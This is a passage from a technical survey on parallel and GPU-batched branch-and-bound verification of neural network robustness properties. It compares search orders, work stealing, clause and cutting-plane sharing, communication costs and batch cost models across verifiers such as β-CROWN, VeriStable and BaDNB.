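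| Test | Queries | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, handwritten digits | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, colour images | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, handwritten digits | 178 | 161 | 131 | 162 |
| Oliva, colour images | 512 | 115 | 176 | 377 |

The new orders made little difference on digits but solved about three times as many colour-image queries as breadth-first search. The comparison with α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on β-CROWN, is less informative because α,β-CROWN relies on GPUs for its speed, and both papers list a machine with eight processor cores and no GPU.

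ABONN's largest speedups over breadth-first search were 15.2 times on digits and 24.7 times on colour images, and Oliva's were 25 and 80 times. Oliva's median speedup was only about 2.2 times, and on one query the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the baseline. As expected, the gains came mainly from violated properties. When the property held, Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search.

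ABONN also ran faster on some properties that held, which should not happen if both orders build the same tree. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that their order leads the splitting rule to choose better neurons. If so, the rule depends on more than the subproblem, and a parallel schedule could also change the size of the tree.

The score may contribute less than it appears to. In a digit classifier with 512 ReLUs and λ at 0.5, ten extra levels of depth add only 0.01 to the score, so the order depends mostly on the bound. Yet when Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 queries, Oliva's average speedup stayed between 3.39 and 4.69. At λ = 1 the score depends only on depth, so the search is essentially depth-first. Much of the gain may therefore come from going deep early, as in the experiment by Bak and colleagues.

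Both algorithms expand one leaf at a time. If eight workers started from the root with the same scores, a greedy rule would send all eight to the same leaf. Parallel game-playing programs often avoid this by temporarily lowering a node's score while a worker is processing it. Random choices, as in Oliva's annealing version, also spread the workers out. If the workers ran on separate machines, the scores near the root would be slightly out of date, but a worker would need to send an update only when the highest score in its subtree changed.

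A good search order also matters less with more workers. In the earlier small example by Fukuda and colleagues, breadth-first search bounds all seven nodes, while ABONN bounds only five. Four workers would bound the whole third level at once, so either order would finish in three steps.

### When more workers take longer

Lai and Sahni showed in 1984 that parallel branch-and-bound can take longer with more processors. The speedup can also exceed the number of processors. These speedup anomalies occur because extra workers change the order in which the search reaches nodes.

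A tree of just 15 nodes can produce both effects. The root splits into A and B, A splits into A1 and A2, B splits into B1 and B2, and each of these four splits into two leaves. Every node takes one step. A single worker searches depth-first, left child first, so it finishes everything below A before starting B.

Now suppose two workers share one stack and always take the two newest subproblems. In step 2 they process A and B, then push A's children onto the stack, followed by B's. B's children are now on top, so both workers go into that subtree and don't reach A1 and A2 until step 6.

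| Only counterexample | One worker | Two workers, one stack | Two workers, own deques |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A1 | 3 steps | 6 steps | 3 steps |
| At B1 | 10 steps | 3 steps | 3 steps |
| None (property holds) | 15 steps | 8 steps | 8 steps |

If the counterexample is at A1, adding a second worker doubles the running time, and a larger subtree below B would delay the result further. If the counterexample is at B1, two workers are 3.3 times as fast as one. If the property holds, the speedup is 1.9, which is ordinary for two workers.

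The last column shows an advantage of work stealing. If steals take no time, workers with their own deques never find the first counterexample later than a single worker would with the same splitting rule. At any moment, some worker holds the subproblem that leads to that counterexample. This worker takes its newest subproblem first, so everything it processes beforehand also comes earlier in the sequential order. A thief that steals the subproblem starts on it immediately. The guarantee only compares several workers with one, so adding a third worker can still delay a counterexample that two would have found early.

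The guarantee does not apply to nnenum, which uses a global queue and sometimes took longer to find a counterexample with twelve threads than with one. On another network, twelve threads on a six-core laptop cut the time from 94 seconds to 2, a speedup of about 47 times.

### Sharing neuron bounds

A yes-or-no query has no incumbent to share, but workers can still derive facts that are useful to other workers. They must track where each fact is valid, because using one in the wrong subtree could produce a false proof.

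Bounds on a neuron's input are the simplest information for workers to share. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, give an example with four ReLUs. Before any split, bound propagation places one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9, and a linear program tightens the range to 0 to 0.9. The neuron is therefore always active. This result doesn't depend on any split, so it holds in the whole tree, and once a worker sends it to the others, none of them needs to split that neuron.

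Their verifier, VeriStable, also tightens bounds further down the search tree. It starts with the neurons whose bounds are closest to zero, since a small improvement may settle their state. The new bounds assume the splits made so far, so they hold only in the subtree below those splits. A worker can pass them to the subproblem's children, or to a thief that steals one of those children, but must not send them to workers in other subtrees.

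Inheriting bounds already saves time on a single core. Bak and colleagues store all of the current layer's neuron bounds with each path. If a neuron cannot change sign in the parent, it cannot do so in either child, so the verifier does not recompute its bounds. Storing the bounds takes more memory and makes each path slower to copy, but on one ACAS Xu query it reduced the time from 159 to 129 seconds.

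### Conflict clauses

Closing a subproblem also shows that no counterexample has its combination of splits. SAT solvers, which search for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, record such a result as a conflict clause. If a worker closes the subproblem in which neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive and neuron 3 is active, the clause rules out that combination for the rest of the query.

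As it stands, this clause cannot help any other worker on the same tree. Every other branch differs from this one in at least one of the three splits, so the forbidden combination never recurs. The clause becomes useful when the verifier can shorten it. If the proof did not use the split on neuron 1, the verifier can drop that split, and the shorter clause rules out every case with neuron 2 inactive and neuron 3 active. A worker on the other side of the first split can then fix neuron 3 as inactive whenever neuron 2 is inactive, and skip a subtree without bounding it.

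The verifier can't always drop a split safely. If the proof used neuron bounds that relied on neuron 1 being active, the clause without that split may be false. Clauses also depend on the query. A clause learned at one radius remains valid for smaller radii but may fail for larger ones.

VeriStable builds on NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines clause learning with bound propagation and explores one subproblem at a time. In each round, VeriStable selects a group of open subproblems, up to 4,000 in the experiments, and processes them in parallel, either closing each one or splitting it once. When all are finished, it collects the new clauses and uses them in the next round. Because each subproblem advances the tree by only one level, Duong and colleagues expect the loads within a round to be roughly equal. Working in rounds avoids synchronising clauses between workers at different stages, but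 every worker has to wait for the slowest subproblem in the round.

VeriStable also restarts when it has processed too many subproblems or too many remain open. It discards the tree and splits neurons in a different order, but keeps the clauses. Even a clause that lists every split of an old branch can prune the new tree. For example, if the search now splits neurons 2 and 3 first, the three-neuron clause above fixes the state of neuron 1 on one of the branches.

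Duong and colleagues tested these features on 51 digit-classifier queries. They had removed any query that two leading verifiers could solve in 200 seconds and any that no tool could solve. Each run had a 900-second limit on a machine with 64 cores and a GPU.

| Version | Queries solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| With tighter neuron bounds | 6 | 833 |
| With parallel rounds | 14 | 713 |
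| With parallel rounds and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| With parallel rounds and tighter neuron bounds | 38 | 431 |
| With all three | 48 | 330 |

Parallel rounds and tighter bounds help much more together than separately. Duong and colleagues explain that tighter bounds narrow the tree, so each round covers a larger share of it. The experiment does not show how much clause sharing contributes, because every version with parallel rounds also shares clauses. Restarts use the saved clauses, but they also change the splitting order, so their gain could come from either.

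Sharing too many clauses can also slow the workers down, since each has to check every clause it receives. Parallel SAT solvers therefore usually share only the shorter or otherwise more promising clauses. Shorter clauses rule out more combinations of neuron states. A clause on two neurons rules out a quarter of them, while one on 20 neurons rules out about one in a million. A verifier whose bounding calls take seconds can spend more time checking clauses than a SAT solver can.

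### Cutting planes

A clause takes effect only once the search has fixed all but one of its neurons. The same information can take effect earlier as a cutting plane, which is a linear inequality added to the relaxation to exclude combinations of neuron states that no counterexample can have.

To write one, give each neuron i a variable aᵢ that equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. For the closed subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 active and neuron 2 inactive, the inequality is

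a₁ − a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1.

The forbidden combination gives 2, which violates the inequality, while the other seven satisfy it. If the proof did not need neuron 1, the inequality becomes a₃ ≤ a₂. The relaxation allows fractional values, so without this inequality it might use a₂ = 0.3 and a₃ = 0.6. The inequality excludes that point even though the search has split neither neuron, and this may improve the bound.

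*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from relationships between neurons in subproblems the verifier has already closed. The paper reports that BICCOS outperforms many tools from the verification competition and solves benchmarks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods. These results suggest that the planes are useful, but don't necessarily show that exchanging them between machines helps.

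A plane of this kind is valid throughout the query under the same conditions as a clause. It may exclude real inputs, but only ones that satisfy the property. The verifier can therefore use the new bound to show that no counterexample exists, but not as a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. To find the exact minimum, workers must also record the threshold at which each subproblem closed.

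### Sending state or recomputing it

As in ParaSCIP, a message needs to contain only the changes that define a subproblem, which are the splits in a verifier. Each split takes five bytes, four for the neuron's number and one for its state, so forty splits take 200 bytes. Anything else in the message only saves the receiver some computation.

The table shows how quickly this extra data can grow. The figures are based on a network with 10,000 neurons in five equal hidden layers, four bytes per number and a 10 Gbit/s connection. Transfer times exclude latency.

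| Data | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Forty splits | 200 bytes | 0.16 microseconds |
| Multipliers for the final bound, 1,000 unstable neurons | 4 KB | 3 microseconds |
| Lower and upper bounds for all neurons | 80 KB | 64 microseconds |
| Separate multipliers for each neuron's bounds, 1,000 unstable neurons | 3.2 MB | 2.6 milliseconds |
| The same, if all 10,000 neurons are unstable | 320 MB | 0.26 seconds |

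The last two rows follow from how β-CROWN tightens its relaxation. It adjusts one slope for each unstable ReLU and one multiplier for each split, and the table counts both as multipliers. The list is short if only the final margin is optimised. But Wang and colleagues can also optimise the bounds of neurons inside the network, and each of those neurons then has its own set of slopes and multipliers. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of unstable neurons.

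For small messages, latency matters more than size. If a message listing forty splits takes a millisecond to arrive, adding 80 KB of neuron bounds increases the delivery time by only about 6%. Compressing the list of splits would save almost no time.

Whether to send or recompute the larger items depends on the speed of the bounding method. BaBSR takes 2.3 seconds for an average branch. The connection can carry 2.9 GB in that time, so sending almost any saved state is faster than repeating the work. β-CROWN averages 0.44 milliseconds per subproblem, in which the connection can carry 550 KB. That is enough for the neuron bounds but not for 3.2 MB of multipliers. This comparison slightly understates the time needed to recompute, because the 0.44 milliseconds is averaged over many subproblems that share a GPU pass, and a single subproblem would take longer.

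The receiver can apply all forty splits at once and compute new bounds in one call, instead of repeating the forty bounding calls that led to the subproblem. It could also start from the root's neuron bounds, which every worker has. These bounds are valid but looser, so the receiver may need extra splits later.

Network load also depends on how often subproblems move. At 0.44 milliseconds per branch, a worker processes about 2,270 subproblems per second. If a master sent each subproblem with its neuron bounds, seven such workers would fill its 10 Gbit/s connection. Sending them only the split lists would use about 0.25% of it. Under work stealing, one transfer can give a worker a whole subtree, so even a few megabytes may be little data per node.

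Workers can also shrink a message by rounding its numbers. Any slope between 0 and 1 and any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound, so rounding them within those limits may loosen the bound but can't make it invalid. The receiver can even set all the multipliers for the splits to zero, which gives the ordinary CROWN bound. But the sender must round each neuron's lower bound down and its upper bound up, because a range that is even slightly too narrow could exclude a real counterexample.

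## Bounding subproblems in batches on one GPU

A verifier that runs on one GPU avoids nearly all of this communication. A single program keeps the whole frontier, bounds a large batch of subproblems in each GPU pass, and updates the frontier before the next pass. α,β-CROWN works this way, as did several earlier GPU verifiers.

### One round of the batched loop

The loop below follows Wang and colleagues' loop for β-CROWN. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a very similar loop for an earlier verifier, usually called Fast-and-Complete. The pool is the stored frontier, and B is the largest number of subproblems that one pass can bound.

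```
bound the original query; if still open, put it in pool
while pool is not empty:
    parents ← up to B/2 subproblems from pool
    choose one unstable neuron to split in each parent
    children ← both parts of every parent, stacked as one batch
    repeat 20 times:
        compute a lower bound for every child in one pass
        adjust every child's slopes and multipliers
    if a trial input violates the property: return "violated"
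    discard children with a positive bound
    return the other children to pool
return "verified"
```

Published batch sizes usually count the parents. With a batch size of 1,024, β-CROWN can bound 2,048 children at once.

The program stacks the children into tensors (arrays of numbers) with one row per subproblem. Both papers test Base, a small image classifier with 3,172 ReLUs. For 1,024 children, the lower bounds on its neurons fill an array of 1,024 rows and 3,172 columns, and a second array holds the upper bounds. A split changes one entry per child, setting the split neuron's lower bound to zero in the active child and its upper bound to zero in the inactive child.

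Every row uses the same network weights, so one matrix product per layer can process the whole batch. The 20 repetitions are β-CROWN's gradient steps, and each step covers all rows at once.

β-CROWN also saves time by optimising the bounds of neurons inside the network only once, at the root. Later rounds change the bounds of split neurons and leave the rest alone. De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of a similar choice in their own GPU verifier, BaDNB. On Base, computing these bounds only at the root raised the average number of subproblems from about 56,800 to 97,200, because the bounds were looser. But the average time per subproblem halved, from 6.8 to 3.4 milliseconds, and the average time per query fell from 385 to 329 seconds.

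The GPU can also choose splits in batches. BaDNB's rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses a fast score to shortlist up to two neurons per layer. It then computes quick bounds for both children of each candidate and picks the candidate for which the smaller of the two bounds is largest. A network with three hidden layers has up to six candidates, so each parent needs up to twelve quick bounds. De Palma and colleagues found that this takes negligible time compared with the main bounding step.

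Because FSB scores a split by its weaker child, it favours splits that improve both children and should produce more balanced trees. On a network called Deep, FSB averaged 1,702 subproblems and 32 seconds, compared with 15,443 subproblems and 234 seconds for the older BaBSR rule.

### Why the load balances without stealing

Every subproblem in a batch goes through the same operations the same number of times. Bounding a subproblem that is about to close therefore takes as long as bounding one with a thousand descendants, and no part of the GPU waits for a slow subproblem. With linear programs, the solve time can differ from one subproblem to the next.

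All rows also come from one pool, so a large subtree adds rows to later batches instead of keeping one worker busy while the others are idle. Within a pass, the GPU's hardware and software divide the matrix products among its cores.

The pool resembles the central queue of a master-worker system, but the program accesses it only once per round and moves hundreds of subproblems each time. The program can also use these rounds to exchange other information, as VeriStable does with its clauses.

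The eight uneven subtrees from the earlier example have 1,000 nodes in total and no path longer than 30 nodes. If a batch has room for the whole frontier, the first round bounds the top node of each subtree, the second bounds all their children, and so on. The search ends after at most 30 rounds, even if one subtree has 700 of the nodes, because the number of rounds depends only on the longest path.

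### A cost model for the batch

A simple model shows how much time batching saves. Suppose that bounding B subproblems in one pass, including all gradient steps, takes

t(B) = 20 ms + 0.05 ms × B.

The fixed 20 milliseconds covers work that doesn't depend on the batch size, such as starting each operation on the GPU. The other term is the extra time for each row. Both numbers are made up for illustration.

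| Subproblems in the pass | Time for the pass | Time per subproblem | Fixed cost as share of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.05 ms | 20.05 ms | 99.8% |
| 16 | 20.8 ms | 1.3 ms | 96% |
| 128 | 26.4 ms | 0.21 ms | 76% |
| 400 | 40 ms | 0.10 ms | 50% |
| 1,024 | 71.2 ms | 0.07 ms | 28% |
| 4,096 | 224.8 ms | 0.055 ms | 9% |

Bounding subproblems in batches of 1,024 takes about 0.07 milliseconds per subproblem, nearly 290 times less than bounding one alone. Increasing the batch size to 4,096 cuts the time per subproblem by only another fifth but needs about four times as much memory for the subproblems.

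If a query needs R rounds and W subproblems in total, it takes 20R + 0.05W milliseconds. The earlier argument for eight workers also applies to a batch. At most W/B rounds fill it and at most D rounds don't, where D is again the number of nodes on the tree's longest path. Therefore

total time ≤ 20 × (W/B + D) + 0.05 × W milliseconds.

Bounding the 1,000 nodes of the eight subtrees in 30 rounds takes 650 milliseconds, of which 600 are fixed overhead and 50 are spent on the rows. Bounding the same nodes one at a time takes 20 seconds, so batching is 31 times as fast. However, the average batch has only 33 rows, and fixed overhead takes up 92% of the time. A tree of 500,000 nodes with the same depth uses the GPU much more efficiently. With B = 1,024, bounding it takes at most 35.4 seconds, of which the depth accounts for only 0.6.

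Searching a tree level by level suits counting problems especially well. In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) measure how much of an input region violates a property. The program must explore the whole tree because one counterexample doesn't end the search. They estimate that checking 20,480 nodes one at a time, at five seconds each, would take 28 hours. Their method checks all the nodes on a level together on a GPU, so it needs one pass per level if each level fits in memory.

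Marzari and colleagues report that this makes counting practical for robot-navigation networks that earlier methods handled poorly. They also introduced tighter bounds, so the improvement doesn't come from the GPU alone.

### Filling the batch

During ramp-up, the batches are mostly empty. Even if no subproblems close and the batch doubles every round, reaching a full batch of 1,024 takes ten rounds after the root and, in the model, 302 milliseconds. Most of that time is fixed overhead. The first nine rounds take 231 milliseconds to bound 1,022 subproblems, which a single pass could have bounded in 71 milliseconds.

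This loss hardly matters in a search that lasts a minute, but it can dominate a short one. It also grows if one child of each split closes immediately, because the frontier then never has more than one open subproblem and each pass takes 20.1 milliseconds to bound just two children.

Xu and colleagues point out that a verifier can fill the batch by splitting a single subproblem on several neurons at once. Splitting on ten neurons produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subproblems, one for each combination of the neurons' states. Bounding them in one pass takes 71 milliseconds, while ten separate rounds would take 302 milliseconds.

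The verifier has to choose all ten neurons before it has the result of any split. In a normal search, it could choose a different second neuron on each side of the first split, and it would stop splitting any branch that closed. Splitting ten times at once wastes rows on the descendants of subproblems that would have closed after one or two splits.

The waste can still be worthwhile when the GPU has spare capacity. In the chain where one child always closes, splitting on k neurons at once advances the search by k levels if the verifier can predict which neurons it would have split along the open branch. This takes 20 + 0.05 × 2ᵏ milliseconds.

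| Neurons split at once | Rows in the pass | Time per level of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20.1 ms |
| 4 | 16 | 5.2 ms |
| 7 | 128 | 3.8 ms |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.1 ms |

Splitting seven neurons at once is best here and makes the search 5.3 times as fast, although a search that split one neuron at a time would need only 14 of every 128 rows. If the verifier poorly predicts which neurons to split, it may need more levels and lose some of this speedup.

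A verifier can also use spare GPU capacity to tighten bounds. Fast-and-Complete bounds the original query alone and runs 100 gradient steps on it, but at most ten on later batches. The extra steps add little to the total time, and the tighter neuron bounds can help every later subproblem. A verifier could also batch subproblems from several queries on the same network. For an image given to a ten-label classifier, these could be the nine queries that check the rival labels.

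### Rows that finish early

Some child subproblems have a positive bound after two or three gradient steps, while others are still open after 20. In the simplest implementation, the finished subproblems stay in the batch, and the GPU keeps improving bounds that are already good enough.

Suppose the model's time is divided equally among the 20 steps, so that each takes 1 millisecond plus 0.0025 milliseconds per row. If half of 1,024 rows have a positive bound after five steps, removing them saves 19 of the remaining 53 milliseconds. The actual saving is a little smaller because the program has to test the bounds and copy the open rows into smaller arrays. Removing rows doesn't reduce the fixed 1 millisecond per step, so it helps little in a small batch.

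Fewer steps per round waste less time on easy rows but leave more hard ones to split. BaDNB therefore changes the number of steps during the search. It starts with a small number and moves to a larger one when

recent gain per split < (gain from the extra steps) × (time for the current number of steps) / (time for the larger number).

The left-hand side is a moving average of how much each split raised the bound along the path to the batch's lowest-bound subproblem. BaDNB estimates the gain from extra steps on a test subproblem four levels below the root. For example, if doubling the steps raises the test subproblem's bound by 0.10 and doubles the time, the right-hand side is 0.05, so BaDNB doubles the steps once the moving average falls below 0.05.

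The rule reflects that splits tend to improve the bound less as the tree gets deeper. On Wide, a network with 6,244 ReLUs, changing the number of steps reduced the average number of subproblems from about 44,000 to 11,300. Each subproblem took nearly three times as long, but the average time per query still fell from 230 to 166 seconds. On Base and Deep, the average time fell by less than 10%. BaDNB still applies one setting to the whole batch, so easy subproblems get the extra steps along with the hard ones.

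### Keeping the pool in memory

The pool can outgrow GPU memory even when each batch fits easily. A full round takes B/2 parents out of the pool. If a fraction q of their children close, it returns (1 − q)B, so the pool changes by

(1/2 − q) × B

subproblems. It grows as long as fewer than half of the children close. Over a complete proof, just over half of all subproblems close, so the pool typically grows first and shrinks later.

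Xu and colleagues limited their pool to 12,000 subproblems because of GPU memory. With B = 1,024 and no subproblems closing, a pool reaches that size about 23 rounds after the batch first fills, which takes 1.7 seconds in the model. If 40% of the children close, it takes about eight seconds. Fast-and-Complete sends subproblems to a linear-programming solver once it reaches the limit. The β-CROWN loop also limits its pool, but it stops without an answer when the pool reaches the limit.

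Depth-first search slows the growth in the number of waiting subproblems, but with 512 parents per round it can still leave about 512 of them for each level of depth, or more than 15,000 with 30 levels. BaDNB instead takes the parents with the lowest bounds, which raises the overall lower bound sooner but may keep more subproblems waiting.

The amount of data stored with each subproblem matters as much for memory use as the number of subproblems. For Base, the lower and upper bounds of all neurons take 25 KB per subproblem, or about 305 MB for 12,000 subproblems. That is a small part of the memory on the card that Xu and colleagues used, so slopes and the working data of each pass presumably took up most of the card's memory. Gradient steps need a lot of working data because the GPU must keep results from every layer until it has computed the gradients.

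Large networks therefore require smaller batches. On a 24 GB GPU, Wang and colleagues used batch sizes of up to 4,096 for small convolutional networks, but only ten for a larger one and eight for a residual network. Under the model, each subproblem would take about 1.3 milliseconds for eight parents and their 16 children. This estimate probably overstates the loss of efficiency, because a large network has enough neurons to occupy much of the GPU even when the batch is small.

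Main memory can hold a larger pool, but the program then has to copy each batch to the GPU and back. If the link carries 16 GB per second, copying the neuron bounds of 1,024 subproblems for Base takes 1.6 milliseconds each way, which is short compared with a 71-millisecond pass. But if each subproblem also had 3.2 MB of multipliers, as in the larger network considered earlier, copying the batch one way would take 0.2 seconds, nearly three times as long as the pass.

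A verifier that computes neuron bounds only at the root can avoid most of this copying. It can keep one copy of the root's bounds on the GPU, store each subproblem as a list of splits, and rebuild the rows just before the pass. If it also stores the multipliers for the final bound with each list, a child can start from its parent's values. BaDNB reuses parents' multipliers this way, so each child's bound needs fewer steps.

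The program can also copy the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, but it must then choose the next parents before it knows which of the current children will close. This matters mainly when the property is violated, because the program may process a promising child one round later.

Managing the pool can take longer than copying it. Choosing parents, creating records for children and keeping the pool sorted often run on one CPU core. If these tasks take 0.02 milliseconds per child, a round with 1,024 children grows from 71 to 92 milliseconds, and the GPU is idle for 22% of it. With a GPU ten times as fast, the round would take 28 milliseconds and the GPU would be idle for 74% of it. Storing the pool as a few large arrays helps because the program can select or discard hundreds of subproblems in one operation.

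### Sending hard subproblems to the CPU

Fast-and-Complete needs a CPU solver not only because of memory but also because its bound propagation can miss contradictions between splits. It misses them because it fixes the output of a split neuron but ignores the constraint that the split puts on the input.

An example adapted from Xu and colleagues shows the problem. Two ReLUs with outputs g₁ and g₂ receive the same input x, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the margin is g₁ − g₂ + 0.5. The outputs are always equal, so the true margin is always 0.5. After splits on both neurons, one subproblem has the first inactive and the second active. Bound propagation sets g₁ = 0 and g₂ = x, and finds a minimum margin of −0.5 at x = 1, where the first neuron cannot be inactive. No unstable neurons remain, so further splitting can't close this subproblem.

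A linear program includes both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies them, the margin there is 0.5, and the subproblem closes. Xu and colleagues prove that their verifier is complete as long as a linear program checks every such contradictory leaf. When a linear program closes a subproblem, the verifier next tries to close its parent. If the parent closes too, the verifier discards everything below it, so a few linear programs can remove a large part of the tree.

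The GPU must wait for these linear programs because the loop calls the LP solver between GPU passes. Measurements by De Palma and colleagues give a rough idea of the wait. On Base, a version of BaBSR that solved linear programs on six CPU cores averaged 0.19 seconds per subproblem, while a GPU method averaged 4.9 milliseconds. At those rates, the GPU could bound about 40 subproblems in the time one linear program takes, so a linear program that makes the GPU wait saves time only if it removes more than about 40 subproblems from the search.

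At the same rate, a full pool of 12,000 subproblems would take 39 minutes on six cores. Xu and colleagues used one core and a one-hour time limit, so their fallback could probably finish a full pool in that time only if it discarded large subtrees.

A better arrangement would let the CPU solve a few hard subproblems while the GPU continues with the rest. The CPU's results would then help even if each one replaced only a few GPU subproblems. The program would have to count every subproblem on the CPU as open. The GPU would wait only at the end, if the pool were empty and the CPU were still solving a linear program.

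β-CROWN doesn't need this fallback. Its multipliers represent the constraints from the splits, and with the best multipliers its bound is at least as good as that of the linear program with the same neuron bounds. In the example, a multiplier of 1 on the first neuron's constraint cancels the term −x and gives the correct bound of 0.5. If no input at all satisfies the constraints, the best bound has no upper limit, so enough gradient steps will make it positive.

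Wang and colleagues still used a CPU solver for four small fully connected digit classifiers. Before branch-and-bound could start on the GPU, 16 CPU threads tightened neuron bounds with mixed-integer programs, which could take up to 80% of the time limit. The tighter bounds helped on these networks, but Wang and colleagues say that mixed-integer programs do not scale much beyond them.

### Results from 2020 and 2021

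Three GPU verifiers from this period ran on the same 300 robustness queries, 100 for each of three networks, with a one-hour limit. The table also includes the six-core version of BaBSR. Each entry gives the average time and the share of queries that timed out.

| Verifier | Hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 6 CPU cores, GPU for other steps | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
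| Fast-and-Complete | GTX 1080 Ti | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB | Titan Xp | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | RTX 3090 | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The table doesn't show how much batching contributes, because the GPUs, bounding methods and splitting rules also differ. Xu and colleagues tested this by running Fast-and-Complete with one split at a time and with batches of 200 or 400. On a separate set of queries, batching cut the average time on Base from 94 to 12 seconds for easy queries and from 362 to 42 seconds for medium ones, a speedup of about eight times in both cases. The speedup was 3.5 times on Deep, and only about two times on Wide and on hard Base queries. Many of these Wide and hard Base queries still timed out with batching, however, and each timeout adds an hour to the total no matter how fast the GPU is.

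A factor of eight is much less than the cost model predicts for batches of that size. The early rounds, the work on the CPU and the real time per row all reduce the gain, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The same test shows that large batches help little when the bounds are loose. When Xu and colleagues kept the batches but left out the gradient steps, the verifier was slower than ordinary BaBSR on every set of queries. De Palma and colleagues found the same pattern on Base. With a fast propagation method, they processed an average of 726,000 subproblems per query and timed out on 66% of queries, compared with 7,000 subproblems and 25% of queries with linear programs.

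Bounds that use the split constraints also help when the rest of the verifier stays the same. Wang and colleagues imitated Fast-and-Complete by turning off the split multipliers in their own code, then tested both versions on 200 images with a larger convolutional network. The full version verified 46.5% of the images in an average of 32 seconds, compared with 38.5% in 64 seconds without the multipliers.

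On Base, β-CROWN processed about 32 branches per second on one CPU core and about 1,760 on the GPU, or 56 times as many. The GPU was 97 times as fast on Wide but only eight times as fast on Deep, where the average query needed 41 branches, too few to fill a batch.

The average times on Base differ much less, at 249 seconds for the CPU core and 118 for the GPU, because a few queries timed out. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the other queries averaged about 110 seconds on the CPU and 10.5 on the GPU.

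With 16 CPU cores, the batched program processed 46 branches per second on Base, only 1.5 times as many as with one core. Wang and colleagues suspect that PyTorch, the library that runs their tensor operations, limited the speedup. nnenum's independent threads made much better use of six cores.

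## Several GPUs or machines compared with one GPU

A verifier can use several devices in three ways. It can give each device a different query, divide the search tree of one query among them, or split a network across them when it is too large for one device to store. Only dividing the tree is meant to make a single long query finish sooner, and it has the least evidence from verifiers.

### One query per device

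Researchers who check thousands of images have enough separate queries to occupy many devices. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark drawn from a study in which α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images on each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these alone add up to about 830 hours, or 35 days, on one machine.

Devices can share this work without stealing and with hardly any messages, because each one can take the next query from a list when it is free. No query lasts longer than 1,000 seconds, so the last device finishes at most 17 minutes after the first. Eight devices would take a little over four days to process the timeouts, so this gap is less than 0.3% of the total time.

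But the same 2,994 queries would still time out, including 14% of the queries on one wide network for small colour images. To settle them within the time limit, a verifier needs either a better algorithm or several devices searching the same tree.

Queries that share a machine can also slow each other down. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) ran 16 robustness queries at a time on a 20-core machine, one per core. Although they limited the Gurobi solver to one thread per query, its mixed-integer runs took much longer on average with 16 queries in parallel than with about four. Their branch-and-bound verifiers, which use Gurobi to solve linear programs, varied similarly.

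Lu and Kumar don't give a cause or a figure for the slowdown. Cores in one machine share the connection to memory and part of the cache, and many processors lower their clock speed when all cores are busy. Either could contribute. If 16 simultaneous runs each took 1.5 times as long as a run alone, the machine would do the work of about 10.7 cores without the slowdown. The same contention can affect 16 workers that share one tree, so an estimate of how many cores a query needs should use a rate measured with all the cores busy.

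### One tree divided among several GPUs

*Portable PGAS-Based GPU-Accelerated Branch-And-Bound Algorithms at Scale* (Helbecque, Krishnasamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-level design for optimisation problems. Each GPU has its own pool of subproblems, managed by one CPU core. That core takes subproblems from the pool and has the GPU compute bounds for many of them in parallel. The GPUs work independently, and the CPU cores handle all communication. Work stealing between machines corrects load imbalances.

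In a verifier, each GPU could run the batched loop from the previous section on its own pool. A full batch contains the children of B/2 parents. The CPU process that manages the pool would follow these steps.

```
each process repeats:
    if its pool holds fewer than B/2 subproblems
    and it is not already waiting for a reply:
        request a group from another process
    if a group has arrived: add it to the pool
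    if another process has requested work:
        send half the pool if it holds at least B subproblems,
        otherwise reply that there is nothing to spare
    if the pool is not empty:
        split and bound one batch; return open children to the pool
        if a trial input violates the property: stop everything
when all pools are empty, no GPU is busy
and no group is in transit: return "verified"
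```

A process requests more work before its pool is empty, so the GPU can continue with a smaller batch while the request is pending.

A steal has to transfer a group of subproblems because a GPU pass takes nearly as long for two subproblems as for a few dozen. In the earlier cost model, a thief that receives one parent spends about 10 milliseconds on each child, while one that receives 512 parents spends 0.07 milliseconds on each. A thief that starts with one parent also needs nine more rounds to build a full batch, even if no subproblem closes.

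The right group size depends on the network. De Palma and colleagues used batches of 100 to 1,600 parents, so a steal for their verifier would need to transfer about that many. A much smaller group is enough when bounding one subproblem already occupies much of the GPU. For example, Wang and colleagues used batches of eight parents for a large residual network.

When a thief steals a group of subproblems, it would usually do better to receive only their lists of splits and recompute the multipliers. The lists for 512 subproblems take only about 100 KB. Sending the saved multipliers as well, at 3.2 MB per subproblem, would take 1.3 seconds, as long as 18 full passes.

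A single depth-first worker can send its oldest subproblem, which usually has the largest subtree. The choice is less obvious for a batched pool, which can hold hundreds of subproblems at the same depth. One simple rule is to sort them by depth and bound and send every second one, so that both GPUs get a similar mix. The split may still turn out very uneven, and later steals then have to correct it.

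Even with perfect balancing, a second GPU helps only if the tree is large enough. Suppose G GPUs always share the frontier equally and moving subproblems takes no time. The limit for one GPU then becomes

total time ≤ 20 × (W/(G·B) + D) + 0.05 × W/G milliseconds,

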